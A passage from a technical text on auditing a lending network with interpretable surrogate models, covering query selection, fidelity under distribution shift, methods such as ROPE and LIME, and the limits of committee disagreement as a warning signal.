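Boundary queries have a more lasting benefit when the surrogate can match the network's boundary. If the network refuses everyone who earns less than 22,000 and the tree has the same threshold, they will agree however the distribution of incomes changes. When the surrogate is misspecified, the best fit depends on the distribution. For the network with two intervals, the worst threshold became the best after the inputs narrowed.

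Queries about applicants who will never appear can also use up a small surrogate's capacity. A tree with 16 leaves had an error of at least 3.1% on the slanted boundary between debt and income. If the program uses four of those leaves for such applicants, the error with the remaining 12 is at least 4.2%.

Unlike a tree, a linear surrogate uses the same coefficients for every input, so distant queries can distort its predictions everywhere. Suppose the network's default probability rises by 0.02 for every 1,000 of debt up to 20,000 and then stays at 0.40. Nearly all applicants owe less than 20,000, and a line fitted to them has the right slope. If the auditor instead queries debts spread evenly from 0 to 100,000, the least-squares slope is only 0.002 per 1,000. The surrogate understates the effect of debt tenfold for ordinary applicants and gives someone with no debt a default probability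 of 0.26 instead of 0.

### Implausible queries

An auditor looking for faults may have good reasons to query implausible inputs. Real records contain errors, such as an income entered in pence or an age of 190, and the network will still return a decision. People may also submit unusual combinations of values to cheat the lender. Weiss and colleagues' search used an implausible query to show that the email network accepted "25.net".

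The argument against such queries is that training did not constrain the network's outputs on these inputs. Two networks that agree on every real applicant may give opposite answers about the impossible 19-year-old because they started from different random weights. A surrogate that reproduces those answers is faithful to behavior that affects nobody. Lu and Ester's poor results with uniform synthetic inputs suggest that this is also a problem in practice.

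The synthetic queries used to fit local surrogates can be far from real data. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Rahnama and Boström, 2019) compared LIME's altered copies of each of 717 newsgroup posts with the most similar real posts. Using 20 copies and 20 real posts for each post, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two samples came from the same distribution in all 717 cases. The classifier's outputs on the two samples also differed significantly in 515 cases. For an image-recognition network, the test found differences in both inputs and outputs for all 188 images.

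These results do not show that the altered copies were all implausible. Twenty copies of one post share most of their words, so they would differ from 20 separate posts even if each copy read like a real one. The image comparison was even looser, because it compared altered versions of one picture with random pictures of the same predicted class. Rahnama and Boström found that larger shifts went with lower fidelity in some cases, and they suggest sampling real neighbours instead, but they did not test whether this raises fidelity.

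The auditor can query an input without counting it in the fidelity score. For example, a 45-year-old with one year in the job may be implausible in the original pool, but querying that input shows which of two equally faithful trees uses the same column as the network. The auditor can use the answer only to break the tie. Answers that reveal faults in the network can go in a separate list, so the tree does not need a leaf for each.

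### Fitting for the worst permitted shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method, ROPE, that aims at fidelity under shift directly. It scores a surrogate on the worst change to each input within a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell\big(g(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss when the two models differ. The set $\Delta$ limits how much each column can change and how much all columns can change in total. In the example of age and years in the job, reducing only the years in the job can reverse the network's answer but not the age-based tree's, so that tree scores badly.

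For numerical outputs, the objective also limits the error in the surrogate's estimate of the effect of changing one column. If the average worst-case gap is at most $\epsilon$, the changes in the two models' predictions after a permitted change in one column differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the surrogate's estimate of how a permitted increase in debt affects the network's output is off by at most 0.10 on average.

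For linear surrogates, the program chooses queries by direct comparison, using gradients to search for the permitted input change that makes the surrogate and the network differ most. It then fits the surrogate to the altered input. For rule sets, it draws changes at random and counts a rule as wrong if the network contradicts it on any of them, which changes the objective without changing how queries are chosen.

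In the main experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues explained five-layer networks trained on three sets of records: 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each set came from two places, such as two states. They fitted the surrogates to data from one place and measured fidelity in both. MUSE, one of the rival methods, builds a rule set for the whole network.

| Method | Bail, same place | Bail, new place | School, same place | School, new place | Health, same place | Health, new place |
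|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, several linear models | 79% | 64% | 68% | 57% | 81% | 69% |
| SHAP, several linear models | 76% | 66% | 67% | 59% | 83% | 68% |
| MUSE | 75% | 59% | 66% | 51% | 79% | 61% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 61% | 59% | 57% | 57% | 70% | 68% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64% | 61% | 65% | 63% | 73% | 69% |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 79% | 74% | 70% | 69% | 82% | 76% |
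| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% | 77% | 73% | 71% | 84% | 78% |

The level of fidelity in the new place is a better measure than the percentage drop between the two places, which Lakkaraju and colleagues emphasise. The drop can mislead because a surrogate that guessed at random would lose nothing. On the bail data, ROPE's single logistic regression lost only 3% of its fidelity and LIME lost 19%, yet LIME matched the network more often in the new state.

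By that measure, ROPE's single rule set did better than MUSE by 2, 12 and 8 percentage points. In the original place, it did worse than MUSE by 11 points on bail, 1 on school records and 6 on health. This trade-off is expected when a small surrogate has to cover a wider range of inputs.

The versions with several models seem to avoid the trade-off. ROPE's logistic regressions were at least as faithful as LIME's linear models in the original places, and 7 to 12 points more faithful in the new ones. Both methods used the same number of models, but ROPE fitted one to each cluster of the data, while LIME fitted each around a single representative input. Fitting ordinary logistic regressions to the same clusters would have shown how much of the gain came from the worst-case objective.

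Lakkaraju and colleagues also created artificial shifts by changing the correlations, averages or variances of up to ten columns. When correlations changed, ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity, and MUSE lost the most. The networks in these tests had learned random labels, so they may have been more irregular than networks trained on a real task. In another test, the model to be explained was a logistic regression fitted to bail data from one state. Using the other state's data, ROPE recovered coefficients about 38% closer to the true ones than LIME or SHAP did.

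### Simplified networks outside their fitting data

Researchers face a similar problem when they replace part of a network with something simpler. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small language models on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then compressed the vectors that determine one layer's attention to earlier brackets, using 1,000 training strings to choose the compression.

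The simplified model, which kept only four of 32 dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

Another simplification made the layer attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. This version needed no data to fit, and it matched the original on everything except strings nested deeper than those in training. On those strings it was slightly more accurate than the original, so an analyst relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy.

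In larger models trained on Java code, compression reduced agreement more on other programming languages than on Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The size of the gap between Java and other languages also depended on the task. For words that had appeared earlier in the same function, compressing one component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other languages. Testing several kinds of shift is therefore useful, because a surrogate that stays faithful under one can fail under another.

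Friedman and colleagues think fitting the compression to some shifted data might help in certain cases. They also warn that the compression may still discard a feature that matters for new inputs if that feature accounts for too little variation. A small tree has a similar limit, since its 15 questions may not include one that matters only for a rare group.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied tools that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. They realigned these tools to a new kind of text using about 2,048 internal activity vectors from it. One measure was how much the model's prediction loss changed when the tool's reconstruction replaced the real activity. For GPT-2 on prompts designed to provoke false statements, the change was 0.0473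 with the original tool and 0.0014 after realignment. Retraining the tool from scratch on 100 million tokens gave a change of 0.2763, worse than with the original tool.

The gain was usually smaller elsewhere. With a larger model on the same prompts, realignment reduced the figure from 0.0354 to 0.0276. The main results include no figures for familiar text, so they show that adaptation helps but not how much the shift had reduced fidelity. The auditor could do the equivalent by querying the network on 2,000 of the new applicants and refitting the tree, which is easy while the network is still available.

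Sampling can miss the inputs on which a replacement is worst. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead calculate an upper limit on the gap between part of a language model and its replacement over a whole region, such as all the versions of a sentence that synonyms could produce. Using this limit when training a replacement for GPT-2 reduced the limit by about 90%. Such a limit holds for every distribution within the region, so the auditor would not have to guess $D'$. But calculating it requires the network's weights, and it is uninformative for a misspecified tree that returns only labels, because there is nearly always some input on which the tree and the network differ.

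### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to test whether committee, uncertainty or boundary queries give an interpretable surrogate better fidelity under distribution shift than random queries do. Lakkaraju and colleagues come closest, since the linear version of their method searches for disagreements with the network. But they compared it with other explanation methods, not with the same surrogate fitted to the same number of random perturbations.

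The experiment would be simple to run on networks like the lender's:

1. Build two pools of 50,000 inputs. The ordinary pool contains real applicants. Half of the widened pool is real too, and the other half consists of artificial applicants whose columns vary independently and extend somewhat beyond the observed ranges.
2. From each pool, make 5,000 queries with each of five rules: random, uncertainty, committee, boundary search and direct comparison. Count every query that a rule uses, including those spent on bisection or on finding disagreements.
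3. Fit a tree of depth four with the same program each time, after 1,000 queries and again after 5,000.
4. Measure fidelity on ordinary applicants and on several shifts fixed in advance: a larger share of young people, age and years in the job made independent, incomes above the highest in the ordinary pool, and a real later year.
5. Repeat everything with new seed sets, and on several networks.

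Random queries from the widened pool are an essential control. Suppose that, once age and years in the job are independent, fidelity is 75% with random queries from the ordinary pool, 84% with random queries from the widened pool and 85% with committee queries from the widened pool. Anyone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the committee with ten points, nine of which came from widening the pool. The control also loses little fidelity on familiar inputs, because half of the widened pool is real and so every group of applicants gets, on average, at least half as many random queries as it would from the ordinary pool.

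Each tree in steps 2 and 3 should be fitted both with and without weights. An unweighted tree fitted to the widened pool trades some fidelity on real applicants for fidelity on artificial ones, and that loss might be mistaken for a failure of the querying rule.

Computing time is no obstacle. Testing five rules on two pools, with about 72 runs of each combination, requires about 720 runs per network. If fitting the trees takes 2.5 seconds per run, all the fitting for one network takes about half an hour.

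### Disagreement as a warning signal

The auditor could keep the committee after delivering the tree and use it to check new applicants. If the members disagree about an applicant, the loan officer would know not to rely on the tree's explanation.

Disagreement ranks whole groups of inputs well. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for predicting how models will perform on new data, reports a rank correlation between agreement and performance of 0.926 on one shifted image collection and 0.979 on another. An auditor could similarly use committee disagreement to decide which of the lender's branches to check first.

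Disagreement is less useful for certifying that a particular answer is right. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested it on language models that simulate survey respondents. A randomly chosen invalid estimate had more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one 87% of the time. But keeping only the 80% of estimates with the least disagreement reduced the invalid share from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only estimates the study could classify as valid or invalid. About half of the estimates that passed the filter could not be classified.

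Trees are particularly weak far from the fitting data. Suppose no tree in the committee has an income split above 80,000. Each tree then makes the same prediction for an applicant who earns 85,000 and an otherwise identical one who earns 400,000, so if the trees agree about the first, they also agree about the second. But the network's output can keep changing with income and may cross the decision boundary between those two incomes.

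*Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) reports that the variance of random forests stays constant in unexplored areas. Choosing split points at random improved the estimates between data points but not beyond them. *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (2015) describes Mondrian forests, whose uncertainty is better calibrated far from the data, so they might be better at flagging such inputs.

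Other committees can fail in the same way. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes an ensemble of ReLU networks whose members extrapolated linearly in the same direction outside their training range, so they agreed but were badly wrong. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) left one molecule at a time out of the training data. For most predictions on the omitted molecule, the committee's disagreement understated the true error.

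A short calculation shows why agreement can be misleading. Suppose $J$ members make errors with variance $\sigma^2$ around zero, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns AI models that grade answers, gives the expected disagreement on the left. The expected squared error of the members' average is on the right:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho) \qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

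With five members and $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, uncorrelated errors give a disagreement of 0.032 and a squared error of 0.008 for the average prediction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the squared error rises almost fivefold to 0.037, but the disagreement that should warn of it falls tenfold to 0.0032.

Such correlation often arises because candidates share the same form. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) analyses candidates ranked by their disagreement with the majority, and gives the example of several linear models fitted to a curved boundary. Suppose eight linear formulas misjudge the same 4% of applicants, and one tree judges those applicants correctly. The tree then appears to be wrong on that 4% because it disagrees with the majority, and the formulas' shared mistake does not count against them. Including several forms of surrogate helps, as long as no single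 form supplies most of the votes.

The auditor can measure this blind spot while the network is available. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of comparisons between pairs of models in which both give the same wrong answer. A committee of five gives ten comparisons per applicant. If both models give the same wrong answer in 6% of comparisons on shifted inputs, no alarm based on disagreement between pairs can detect those errors.

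Another approach is to search for a critic, a surrogate that matches the answers collected so far but differs as much as possible from the chosen surrogate on new inputs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) studies methods that use the largest disagreement found to put an upper bound on a model's error under distribution shift. If the search misses a stronger critic, the bound can fall below the true error. The auditor has a further difficulty, because the network may differ from the tree in ways that no critic of the same small form can reproduce.

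For most auditors, querying the network is a better check than any of these signals. If fidelity is around 90%, 400 random queries from the new applicants estimate it to within about three percentage points, and the estimate counts errors that every surrogate shares. The auditor can then query the applicants on whom the surrogates disagree most to find out what has changed. A disagreement alarm is most useful when the network is slow or the lender has withdrawn access to it.
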